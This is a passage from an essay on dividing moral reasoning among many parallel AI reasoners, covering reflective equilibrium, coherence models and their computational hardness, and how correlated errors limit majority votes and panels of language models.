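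The run still shows that breadth can help produce a deep result quickly, at least when a proof can be checked. After the agents finished, another model spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step. With a check like this, 9,999 agents can fail as long as one succeeds. If the same agents had spent 88 hours on population ethics, they might well have produced thousands of arguments, and someone would still have had to decide which ones to believe.

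*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) shows mathematically how much such checks can do. In its model, agents assess small parts of a task while checkers test whether groups of parts fit together. One example is a short proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, with an arithmetic slip in the third of its four steps. When agents give no verdict or checkers fail to respond, overlapping checks can often fill the gaps. Some clusters of claims stay unresolved however many rounds the agents run, but adding checks in the right places can resolve the small ones.

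The results assume that a checker never approves a false claim. This is a fair assumption for Lean, but people and models reviewing a moral argument will sometimes approve a bad step with complete confidence. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik's theory does not cover such errors.

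## Why coherence makes moral justification hard to split

In Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik's theory, checkers test whether neighbouring parts of an argument fit together. Coherentists give fit a much larger role, holding that a belief is justified by how well it fits with the rest of a person's beliefs. If this is right, a worker who sees one piece of a moral question may be unable to justify any answer to it, however carefully they reason.

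Coherentism responds to an old problem about reasons. Someone who says that shrimp farming is wrong because it causes suffering needs a reason for thinking that suffering matters, then a reason for that reason, and so on without end. Foundationalists end the chain with beliefs that need no support from other beliefs. Most coherentists deny that justification runs along a chain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* illustrates their view with comparisons from two philosophers. Otto Neurath compared our beliefs to a ship whose crew must replace defective parts while at sea, and W. V. Quine compared them to a web that stands or falls as a whole.

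In Quine's picture, any belief may bear on any other. Jerry Fodor made the same point about science in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983): botany in principle constrains astronomy, if only someone could find the connection. Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025), in *Reflective equilibrium*, describe an example of such a connection in ethics, which they take from the philosopher Manuel Cordes. British law used to forbid trying a person twice for the same crime. DNA testing then made it possible to prove guilt long after an acquittal, so the rule began to look unjust, and lawmakers dropped it for serious crimes. A worker asked only about fair trials would probably not have considered advances in genetics.

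### Reflective equilibrium

The best-known method for making moral beliefs cohere began in logic. In the 1950s, Nelson Goodman proposed that people justify rules of inference by comparing them with the particular inferences they accept and adjusting both until they agree. John Rawls brought the idea into ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called the resulting state "reflective equilibrium".

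Rawls's method starts from considered judgments, which people make when they are calm and well informed and have nothing to gain from the answer. They then look for principles that fit these judgments. Suppose someone believes in always saving the most lives, but also thinks it would be wrong to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would kill five people. They can add an exception to the principle or change their mind about pushing the man. Either change may conflict with what they think about war or medicine, so they may have to revise their principles and judgments several times.

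Norman Daniels developed a wider version of reflective equilibrium, which Rawls also endorsed, that includes background theories, such as accounts of what makes someone the same person over time or of how societies work. Knight, in *Reflective Equilibrium*, calls this version impossibly demanding in its pure form, because people must consider every plausible principle and all the arguments for and against it, and those arguments keep suggesting new variants of the principles.

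Parallel reasoners could help a lot with that search. A thousand copies of a model could each develop a different variant of utilitarianism and test it on hard cases. The difficult part is reconciling all their findings afterwards.

### The argument from holism

The argument against splitting moral questions goes like this:

1. Whether a moral belief is justified depends on how it fits with the whole set of beliefs.
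2. A worker on a subtask sees only part of that set.
3. Nobody can tell whether an answer fits the whole set by looking at part of it.

It follows that no worker can settle even their own part of the question.

Foundationalists deny that justification depends on the whole set of beliefs. If the badness of pain needs no further support, a worker can reason from it, and the result will be justified whatever the other workers find. This reply is sound, but it may apply to few moral questions. We can't work out from the badness of pain alone how to weigh one person's great pain against many people's mild pain. Many foundationalists also allow other beliefs to overrule their starting points, which makes justification depend largely on the whole set again.

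The argument doesn't need full coherentism. Beisbart and Brun (2024) defend a version of reflective equilibrium that doesn't imply it in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* On their account, some beliefs can have credibility of their own, for example because they come from a reliable source, but a belief still isn't justified until it has a place in the equilibrium. So a worker who reasons well from credible premises hasn't yet justified the conclusion.

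By design, Ought's volunteers each saw only part of the set. This limit applies much less to AI copies, which start with the same beliefs and can read a long summary of the whole problem. A copy can't see what the others have changed since they last exchanged results, but this gap is much smaller, and more frequent messages would shrink it further.

The last step is the weakest, because beliefs that could affect each other in principle often don't in practice. Someone studying whether shrimp feel pain, for example, can safely ignore inheritance tax. Beisbart and Brun themselves think that justification is ultimately holistic, but that any one inquiry has to deal with one subject. A philosopher working alone also attends to only a few beliefs at a time, and if that made justification impossible, nobody would have justified moral beliefs. The solitary philosopher's real advantage is being able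 to revisit an earlier answer after changing a later one.

Isolation can even improve the result. Daniels requires background theories to have some support other than the judgments that already support the moral principles. In Knight's example of what can go wrong otherwise, someone convinced that nobody should be very badly off could use this conviction to argue that people are never responsible for their choices, then use that conclusion to support the conviction. This counts one conviction twice, though it looks like support from a broad system of beliefs. A worker who studies free will without knowing which answer the theory of justice needs can't make this mistake.

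### Two answers that clash

Suppose one worker studies whether people are ever truly responsible for what they do, and another studies whether criminals deserve to suffer. Each scores every possible answer by how well it fits the evidence and judgments in their own area. Say the first worker gives "no" 10 points and "yes" 9, while the second gives "yes" 10 and "no" 7.

Working alone, they report that nobody is responsible and that criminals deserve to suffer. But people can't deserve to suffer for something they weren't responsible for. If we subtract 5 points for this contradiction, the four possible combinations score as follows.

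| Are people responsible? | Do criminals deserve to suffer? | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 10 + 10 − 5 = 15 |
| Yes | No | 9 + 7 = 16 |
| No | No | 10 + 7 = 17 |
| Yes | Yes | 9 + 10 = 19 |

The two answers that are best separately make the worst combination. *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments* (Huntsman, 2025) illustrates this kind of failure with the Penrose triangle, a drawing in which each corner looks like an ordinary solid object but the whole object could not exist.

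A person who receives only "no" and "yes" can see the contradiction, but can't see that the first worker was almost undecided. If the workers send all four scores instead, that person can add them up to find the best combination. So workers can make useful progress in isolation if they report how good each answer would be, not just which one they prefer. This works when few questions link the parts. If 20 yes-or-no questions linked them, each worker would have to report more than a million scores, one for every combination of answers.

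The workers could also talk. If they see each other's answers and revise at the same moment, both give way, and they end up with "yes" and "no" for 16 points. Each then sees that the conflict is gone and returns to their favourite answer, which brings the total back to 15, and this cycle could repeat forever. If they take turns, they reach 19 when the first worker moves first and 17 when the second does. They stop at either total because neither can improve it alone. Talking removes the contradiction if they take turns, but who moves first determines which view they end up with.

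In the best combination, the first worker changes their mind about free will in order to keep a belief about punishment. Some people will object to this, but Cordes thinks it can be reasonable. Using an example from Peter van Inwagen, he argues that if the evidence doesn't favour either side, someone may reject determinism because that makes their moral beliefs fit together better. A foundationalist could reply that views about punishment are not evidence about free will, so the first answer should stand and the second worker should adjust to it. That would give 17. It would also turn the loop into a chain, in which the second worker has to wait for the first but neither has to go back.

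### A step-by-step model

Philosophers usually describe reflective equilibrium loosely, which makes it hard to say how often such adjustment succeeds. Beisbart, Betz and Brun's *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021) turns the method into a procedure a computer can run.

In their model, a topic is a fixed list of sentences and their negations, together with the logical relations between them. A person's *commitments* are the sentences they accept. These can be jointly inconsistent, but can't include both a sentence and its negation. A *theory* is a consistent set of principles drawn from the same list, and its content is everything that follows from them.

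The model scores each pairing of commitments and theory on three aims, using a scale from 0 to 1 for each:

- *Account* is how well the theory matches the commitments. It equals 1 − (d/N)², where N is the number of sentences without their negations. The distance d goes up by 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for each implication on which the person has no view.
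- *Systematicity* rewards theories that derive a lot from a few principles. It equals 1 − ((k − 1)/m)² for a theory with k principles and m sentences in its content.
- *Faithfulness* is how much of their starting point the person has kept. It equals 1 − (c/N)², where c is the number of initial commitments they have dropped or reversed.

These aims can conflict, since a theory can often match more commitments by adding principles. Beisbart and colleagues therefore calculate the total as a weighted average. In their main examples, the weights are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

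The person first keeps their commitments fixed and picks the theory with the highest total. They then keep the theory fixed and pick the best commitments. They repeat these two steps until neither the theory nor the commitments change. The process always ends, because there are finitely many states and each change raises the total.

One of their examples has seven sentences. Sentence 1 implies 3, 4, 5 and the negation of 6. Sentence 2 implies 5, 6, 7 and the negation of 4. Sentences 1 and 2 therefore work like rival principles, each covering part of the topic. The person starts by accepting sentences 3 to 7, with no view on 1 or 2. Applying the formula to each stage gives these totals.

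| Step | What the person does | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adopts a theory with sentences 2 and 3 as its principles | 0.970 |
| 2 | Rejects sentences 1 and 4 and accepts 2, as the theory implies | 0.987 |
| 3 | Drops sentence 3 from the theory to make it simpler | 0.991 |
| 4 | Drops sentence 3 from their commitments | 0.992 |

After this, nothing changes. Sentence 3 illustrates the holist's point. The person accepted the sentence from the start, and it is consistent with everything they believe at the end. They drop it only because the rest of their view is tidier without it, so a worker examining sentence 3 alone would have found nothing wrong with it.

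The first step was also a tie, because a theory built on sentences 1 and 7 would have scored just as well, and the model breaks ties at random. Two copies could therefore end up with rival principles even if they started with the same beliefs. In communities whose members start from different beliefs, those differences could make agreement harder still.

### How often adjustment finds the best view

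The process can stop before it reaches the highest possible total, because the person never changes theory and commitments together. Beisbart and colleagues tested this with 500 random sets of initial commitments for the seven-sentence topic, and the process reached the highest total in 95 percent of cases. When they varied the weights instead, it did so in 88 percent.

Later results were less encouraging. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, set up 576,000 simulations with 200 networks of arguments. They compared the original process, which considers every possible theory or set of commitments at each step, with one that can change the position on only one sentence at a time. They also tried a simpler scoring formula without the squares.

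| Process | Scoring | End points that were best overall | Best states that the process reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full search at each step | Original | 76% | 49% |
| Full search at each step | Simpler | 73% | 33% |
| One sentence at a time | Original | 33% | 27% |
| One sentence at a time | Simpler | 45% | 14% |

The full search resembles a very favourable division of labour, with only two parts and the best answer found for each given the current answer to the other. About a quarter of its end points still fell short, for the same reason that the two workers could get stuck at 17 points. Searches that made only small, local changes did worse on average, and they succeeded less often as the number of sentences grew.

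Results varied a lot around these averages. When systematicity had more weight than account, changing one sentence at a time under the simpler scoring did about as well as the full search. The topics were also tiny, with at most nine sentences and their negations, and Freivogel and Cacean warn against extending the results to larger ones. The percentages don't show how far the other end points were from the best, and one that came close might be good enough.

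The simulations also suggest that a better way to use many reasoners is to divide the candidates at each step among them. The full search often changed its commitments only once before it stopped, so it took few steps, and the work was in comparing the candidates at each one. Freivogel and Cacean mention a 25-sentence reconstruction of Judith Jarvis Thomson's article on the trolley problem, for which each revision of the commitments would involve about 850 billion candidates. A million reasoners could check about 850,000 each.

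This method divides the work by possible worldview instead of by topic, so each reasoner can judge every commitment alongside the rest. Checking every candidate soon becomes impractical, because each added sentence triples the number of candidates, and ten more would multiply it by about 59,000. Parallel reasoners could instead start from different promising views, adjust each one until it stopped improving, and compare the results. The model has a formula for that comparison, but moral philosophers would first have to agree on how much weight to give simplicity.

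### Updating every belief at once

*Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (Thagard and Verbeurgt, 1997) instead models beliefs as points in a network. A positive link joins two beliefs that support each other, a negative link joins two that conflict, and each link has a weight. A positive link is satisfied if both beliefs are accepted or both are rejected, and a negative link is satisfied if exactly one is accepted. The task is to choose which beliefs to accept and which to reject so that the satisfied links have the greatest possible total weight.

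The simplest serial method takes the beliefs in some order and accepts or rejects each according to how well it fits the decisions already made. This method is fast, but it never reconsiders a decision, so the result depends heavily on the order. Thagard and Verbeurgt suspect that people's limited attention and memory may lead them to reason somewhat like this. A long chain of thought could have the same weakness, so making reasoning serial doesn't by itself make it holistic.

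Their main alternative is a simple artificial neural network. Each belief has a number between −1 and 1 that starts near zero. All the numbers update together in each round. Positive links pull a belief's number towards those of its neighbours, and negative links push it away. When the numbers stop changing, beliefs with numbers above zero count as accepted and the rest as rejected.

Thagard and Verbeurgt report that these networks worked well on more than a dozen cases from the history of science and the law, some with over 150 propositions. All of the networks settled in fewer than 200 rounds, and larger ones didn't need more rounds. Networks for finding analogies, with up to about 400 points and 10,000 links, also needed fewer than 200. Updating 400 points for 200 rounds would take 80,000 steps if done one point at a time, but 200 steps with a processor for each point.

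Each point in the network responds only to its neighbours, yet the network as a whole can become coherent because influence spreads a little further in every round. This is good evidence against the last step of the argument from holism. Holism is therefore a stronger objection to isolated subtasks than to parallel work in which the reasoners communicate. A worker in Ought's tree who sends one answer and leaves takes part in only one round. If AI reasoners needed 200 rounds of 15 minutes each, they would finish in about two days.

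A network can settle on a view that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, or it might not settle at all, like the two workers who kept changing their minds together. Each point also does simple arithmetic on links that someone else has supplied, whereas a philosopher has to work out which beliefs support which, and may need to invent a belief that wasn't in the network.

Language models could supply many of the links. Huntsman had them rate how consistent pairs of claims were, then used a separate program to find the most coherent division of the claims. In one test, GPT-4 rated claims about a US warship's shooting down of an airliner in 1988. Huntsman judged its ratings better than an expert's in the four cases where they differed most. Each pair can be rated separately, so a large group of copies could rate all of the about 500,000 pairs among a thousand beliefs at once.

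But checking beliefs in pairs can miss a conflict among three. For example, someone might think that people must always save the largest number, that sacrificing one person in a certain trolley case is wrong, and that the one and the five can't both be saved. Any two of these beliefs are compatible, but the three together are not. Thagard and Verbeurgt's method doesn't handle such conflicts, and reasons whose weight changes when they are combined would cause a similar problem.

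A set of beliefs and its exact reverse are also equally coherent. If a person rejects everything they accepted and accepts everything they rejected, every satisfied link stays satisfied, so the score is the same. Some beliefs therefore need priority from the start. In science, Thagard and Verbeurgt give priority to observations and experiments, but they admit that it is less clear what could play this role in ethics. Rawls's considered judgments are an obvious candidate. This supports a modest foundationalism, in which some judgments have initial credibility but can still be rejected if they fit poorly with the person's other beliefs.

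### How hard it is to find the most coherent view

Checking every way to accept or reject 100 beliefs would mean comparing about 10³⁰ possibilities. Thagard and Verbeurgt prove that finding the most coherent one is NP-hard, so no algorithm can always do it in polynomial time unless P equals NP. Their proof uses MAX CUT, the NP-complete problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. MAX CUT is the same as a coherence problem in which every link is negative, so the general coherence problem is at least as hard as MAX CUT.

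They add that the time needed will presumably grow exponentially with the number of beliefs. NP-hardness alone doesn't show this, even if P and NP differ. With n beliefs, the time could grow faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential, as 2^√n does. For 100 beliefs, 2^√n is about a thousand steps, while 2^n is about 10³⁰.

A stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, used to fill this gap. It was the conjecture that exponential time is unavoidable for 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about whether a list of either-or conditions can all hold together. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, which Fortnow discusses in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation the same month, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). A coherence problem with equally weighted links can be rewritten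 as a 3-SAT problem whose size is proportional to the number of links, so such an algorithm also solves it in less than exponential time in that number. The algorithm could still be far too slow for a person's thousands of beliefs.

As with the Sudoku grids, NP-hardness is about the amount of work, not the length of the chain. But in 1991 Alejandro Schäffer and Mihalis Yannakakis showed that finding a division that no single switch would improve is P-complete, even when all links have equal weight. So in the worst case, settling a web of beliefs probably needs a long chain of steps, even for someone who would accept less than the best answer. Judging by Thagard and Verbeurgt's networks, typical cases may be much easier, but nobody has built a realistic network of moral beliefs to test this.

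Approximation has better guarantees. Thagard and Verbeurgt adapted a method for MAX CUT that, on average, achieves at least 87.8 percent of the best possible score. But a high score doesn't guarantee the right answers. In the punishment example, the combination with 17 points has 89 percent of the best score, yet it answers both questions the opposite way from the best-scoring combination.

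## What a majority of AI judgments adds, and how shared errors limit it

Voting avoids the problem of fitting separate answers together, because every voter considers the whole question. It can also be more reliable than a single judgment, and it takes hardly any longer because all the voters can work at once. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, gave the standard account of how much reliability voting adds in his jury theorem, published in 1785.

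### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose n voters, an odd number, choose between two answers, one of which is correct. Each voter is right with the same probability p, and their votes are independent. The majority is then right with probability

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, adding up every k above n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick which k of the n voters are right. If p is above one half, P rises as the group grows and approaches 1. If p is below one half, P falls towards 0.

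With three voters who are each right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right 64.8 percent of the time. With 101 such voters, it is right about 98 percent of the time. But if each voter is right only 40 percent of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2 percent of the time. Voters who are each right 51 percent of the time can also form a majority that is right 98 percent of the time, but it takes about 10,500 of them.

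Some of the theorem's assumptions are easy to relax. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that with more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. If voters pick the right answer 40 percent of the time and each of four wrong answers 15 percent of the time, a large group will almost certainly choose correctly. This works only if the mistakes are scattered, which depends on independence, the hardest assumption to satisfy. Votes are independent if, once we know the correct answer, learning how some voters voted doesn't help us predict how the others will.

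### The effective number of votes

To see what happens without independence, write 1 for a right vote and 0 for a wrong one. A single vote has variance v = p(1 − p), and the average of m independent votes has variance v/m. Now suppose that every pair of votes has correlation ρ, which is 0 if the votes are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. The average of k votes then has variance v(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k, because each vote varies partly in step with the k − 1 others. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the *effective number of votes*:

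m = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

m is the number of independent votes whose average would vary as much as the average of the k correlated votes. As k grows, m approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

| Correlation (ρ) | 9 voters | 100 voters | 1,000,000 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 8.3 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

If the correlation between votes is 0.39, a million voters count as fewer than three independent ones. In Karge's (2026) model, from *Bridging Dependence*, each voter copies an opinion leader with some fixed probability and otherwise relies on their own judgment. If the leader is as accurate as the voters, the correlation between votes is the square of that probability. A correlation of 0.39 is therefore what we would see if everyone copied the same leader about 62 percent of the time.

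If the leader and the voters are each right 60 percent of the time, a million voters who copy the leader this often are no more accurate than one. Whenever the leader is wrong, only about 23 percent of the voters are right, so the majority is wrong too. But if they copied the leader only 10 percent of the time, 54 percent would still be right when the leader was wrong, and a large enough majority would almost always be right. Aksu (2026) proves in *Odds Law* that, in general, a shared cause of error limits the accuracy of large majorities only if it can push the voters below an even chance of being right. The effective number is therefore a useful measure of how much independent information a panel holds, but only a rough guide to its accuracy.

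### Voters with the same evidence

Voters can be dependent even if they never talk to or copy one another. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) describes an innocent person whose hair the wind has blown to a crime scene. Every juror sees the same hair, so adding jurors doesn't add evidence. Someone who knows that a defendant is guilty, and learns that the first ten jurors voted to acquit, will suspect that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to acquit too. Under Condorcet's assumptions, they would learn nothing about the eleventh vote from the first ten.

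In Dietrich and List's model, the truth affects the evidence, which affects the votes. Given the evidence, the jurors vote independently, and each has a better than even chance of reading it as an ideal observer would. As the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to agree with the ideal observer. But misleading evidence can make even the ideal observer wrong, so the chance of a correct verdict approaches the chance that the evidence points to the truth.

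Suppose the evidence points to the correct verdict in 90 percent of cases, and each juror reads it correctly 60 percent of the time. One juror then gives the correct verdict 58 percent of the time and a majority of 101 jurors does so about 88 percent of the time, but no jury of any size can be right more than 90 percent of the time. If guilt and innocence were equally likely before the trial, even a unanimous guilty vote from ten million jurors would leave a 10 percent chance that the defendant was innocent. A court that required 95 percent certainty could never convict on such evidence.

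### Many copies of one model

Copies of one model share their training and the evidence they are given, but their votes are still independent in one sense. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) note in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that repeated answers from a fixed model to the same prompt are separate draws from the same probabilities, like rolls of one die.

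But these probabilities differ from question to question. Suppose a model is right 90 percent of the time on 70 percent of questions, and 20 percent of the time on the rest. A single answer is right 69 percent of the time. A majority vote among a million copies is right on almost all the questions in the first group and almost none in the second, or 70 percent of the time overall. The copies vote independently on any one question, but across all the questions their votes have a correlation of about 0.48.

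Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured how much a real model's repeated votes overlap. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether to accept or reject factual claims, solutions to math problems, computer programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. They assumed that a hidden score leads each voter to accept or reject, and measured overlap as the correlation between these scores. For repeated votes by one model, the median correlation was 1.00 and the mean was 0.84. Taking the majority of three such votes barely reduced errors.

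Much of the copies' shared evidence on moral questions is what people have already written about ethics. If most of that writing contains the same mistake, a million copies could repeat it almost unanimously.

### Panels of different models

The obvious remedy is to use models from different companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, on three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the models judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. Kohli used 1,000 items from each dataset, each labelled by 100 people, and treated the most common label as the correct answer.

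| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes, nine models | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Effective votes, ten people | 5.8 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Accuracy of the models' majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single model | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Predicted accuracy if the models were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |

The panel fell 7.6 to 22 percentage points short of what independent voters with the same error rates would have achieved. This prediction already allowed for some items being harder than others, so shared difficulty explains only part of the gap. The panel never clearly beat its best member, although identifying that member requires an answer key.

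Even unanimity was weak evidence, since the nine models agreed on 319 MNLI items and were wrong on 9.1 percent of them. Independent voters would have been wrong on about 0.02 percent of the items they agreed on. Asking the models to reason before answering raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. Choosing only the best model from each family didn't help either, and in each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two models came from different companies.

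The comparison slightly favors people over the models, because the correct answer was whatever most people said. On the 51 MNLI items that all nine models got wrong, an average of 35 percent of people had chosen the panel's answer, and some of those answers may have been reasonable. But Kohli also found only 2.0 effective votes on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two replies and the correct answers are firmer. The shared errors are therefore unlikely to come only from treating the majority's answer as correct.

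*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency in a much larger study, covering more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if their mistakes were random. On another set, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A panel of more accurate models may therefore be worse at catching the mistakes its members still make, even though they make fewer.

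These shared mistakes remove most of the advantage a majority gains when wrong votes are split among several options. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports an extreme case with Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek making trading calls on company shares. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, so the three models were equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority was right 59.9 percent of the time, below the 64.9 percent predicted for independent voters.

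Li and Hai found an average hidden correlation of about 0.6 between voters from different model families. In their statistical model, if each such voter is wrong 20 percent of the time, a majority of infinitely many is still wrong about 14 percent of the time. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a similar limit. So mixing models helps, but adding more of them soon stops helping.

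### Similar answers to open questions

A vote can only choose among answers that somebody has thought of. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models to answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each, then scored how similar the answers were, with 1 meaning identical. For a single model, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Between different models, averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Most answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared time to a river.

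These scores make the models look more alike than they are. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that 20 to 32 percent of pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8 even when the two answers expressed different ideas. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real similarity remains. The scores also lack a human comparison, and people asked for a metaphor about time might well choose a river too.

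Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the metaphor test with newer models and found a river in 604 of 750 answers (80.5 percent). The other metaphors included a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher, along with 23 comparisons that each appeared in fewer than seven answers, though many of the rarer ones came from answers that listed several metaphors. Changing the prompt made the answers more varied. For moral reflection, this suggests using many copies to search for unusual arguments before holding a vote, because a vote would favor the river and discard rarer answers such as the glacier.

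Models also resemble each other in their moral judgments. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 on 500 short moral cases. Pairs of models reached the same verdict 91.2 percent of the time, compared with 88.1 percent for pairs of people. The gap was larger for the principles they chose as reasons. In everyday cases, two models' principles had an average overlap of 0.69, where 1 means identical sets, compared with 0.42 for two people.

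Machidon and colleagues used the human majority as a point of comparison, not as the moral truth, so nobody can calculate an effective number of votes for these cases. But the models gave similar reasons, which suggests that a second model's verdict adds less than a second person's would.

### How many votes to require

Before an irreversible step, such as settling other star systems, people might require nearly every reasoner on a panel to approve, rather than a simple majority. Suppose five reasoners each wrongly approve a bad proposal 25 percent of the time. If they are independent, all five will approve it about once in 1,000 cases. With the hidden correlation of about 0.6 that Li and Hai found between model families, their formula gives about 5 percent. Requiring unanimity is still safer than relying on one reasoner, but the risk of wrongful approval is about 50 times what it would be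 if the reasoners were independent.

Li and Hai tested several ways of setting the required number of votes. They estimated each model's error rates and correlations on half of the items, then used the other half to compare the losses from wrong approvals and wrong rejections, weighted by how serious each was. Simple majority had an average loss of 60.25 on their scale. Choosing the threshold based on the seriousness of each error, while assuming independence, reduced this to 52.50. Accounting for correlations reduced it only slightly further, to 50.77. Most of the improvement therefore came from considering which mistake would be worse, which a panel can do without measuring correlations.

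They also found that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than approval with some dissent. This can happen when the models' errors are more correlated on bad proposals than on good ones, because unanimous approval may then mean that every model made the same mistake.

### Why a more reliable panel can look more divided

Independent voters disagree often, even when their majority is almost certainly right. Sasahara and colleagues call a panel visibly split if there are at least two votes on each side. For n independent advisers who are each right with probability p and wrong with probability q = 1 − p, the chance of a split is

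1 − qⁿ⁻¹(np + q) − pⁿ⁻¹(nq + p).

The two subtracted terms are the chances that at most one adviser is right and that at most one is wrong. With 20 advisers who are each right 90 percent of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999 percent of cases, but the panel is split, with at least two advisers on each side, in 61 percent of cases. Adding advisers makes both a correct majority and a split more likely.

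If each adviser is right less than 80 percent of the time, a split eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority as the panel grows. This first happens with six advisers at 60 percent accuracy and with 14 at 70 percent. If each of n advisers is right with probability p and wrong with probability q, the chance of a wrong majority shrinks roughly like (2√(pq))ⁿ as n grows, and the chance of near-unanimity shrinks roughly like pⁿ. The two rates are equal when p = 4q, which gives the 80 percent threshold.

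A close vote is still a reason for caution. If 14 independent advisers are each right 70 percent of the time, an 8 to 6 majority is right 84.5 percent of the time. A 2 to 0 vote is equally reliable, because only the margin matters when advisers are independent and equally accurate.

Too little disagreement can also be a warning sign. Kohli's nine models were each wrong about a third of the time on MNLI. If their errors had been independent and all the items equally hard, they would have been unanimous on about 3 percent of the items, but they were unanimous on 32 percent. Easy items explain some of this, and Sasahara and colleagues advise adjusting for difficulty before blaming shared errors. They intend their framework for questions with a correct answer, not for disputes about fairness. But their warning about appearances could still matter when AI systems deliberate on the public's behalf,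 because people might distrust a panel for disagreeing when its agreement would be more worrying.

### Checking the reasons behind the votes

A better way of counting votes may not solve the problem of shared errors. Kohli tried giving more weight to the more accurate judges, and also tried a standard statistical method that estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes. The best stable result closed only about 11 percent of the gap between the panel and independent voters.

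Aksu shows that passing a check multiplies an answer's odds of being right by the chance that the checker accepts a right answer divided by the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If a checker accepts 90 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones, passing triples the odds. An answer with a 60 percent chance of being right then has an 82 percent chance, and one with a 30 percent chance rises to 56 percent. By contrast, voting between two options when each voter has a 30 percent chance of being right would make the group more confident in the wrong answer. Passing a second check triples the odds again only if its mistakes are independent of the first one's.

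*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentAuditor, a system that checks the voters' reasoning where they disagree. It breaks each voter's reasoning into steps and merges matching steps into a tree that branches wherever the voters begin to disagree. At each branching point, an auditor model compares the next few steps on each side and picks the better-supported side. Yang and colleagues trained the auditor on examples in which the popular branch was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so that it wouldn't simply side with the majority.

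Averaged over four kinds of agent team, including one whose members debated first, AgentAuditor was about 3.2 percentage points more accurate than majority voting. Its advantage was clearest when the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right. Majority voting always fails in these cases, but AgentAuditor recovered the right answer in 65 percent of them on school arithmetic and 82 percent on competition mathematics. It is a little slower, because the auditor has to wait for the voters and then work through the branching points in order.

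These tests used small models and questions with known answers. Auditing a moral argument would be harder, partly because the auditor may share the voters' mistakes. When Kim, Garg and colleagues had one model grade others, it overrated those less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. Yang and colleagues used an answer key to show their auditor which branches led to correct answers. Without such a key, an auditor of moral arguments would have to learn from people's opinions about which steps are sound, and those opinions may contain the errors it is supposed to catch.

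## Whether jury theorems apply to moral questions

Political philosophers have argued since the 1980s about whether majorities can find the right answers to moral questions, which have no established answers to check against. Defenders of *epistemic democracy* think that a collective decision gets part of its authority from the procedure's tendency to be right. *Epistemic Democracy and Its Challenges* (Schwartzberg 2015) traces the view to a dispute with social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences. William Riker, a social choice theorist, had argued in 1982 that elections don't reveal a coherent "will of the people". Epistemic democrats replied by treating votes as judgments, which can be correct or mistaken.

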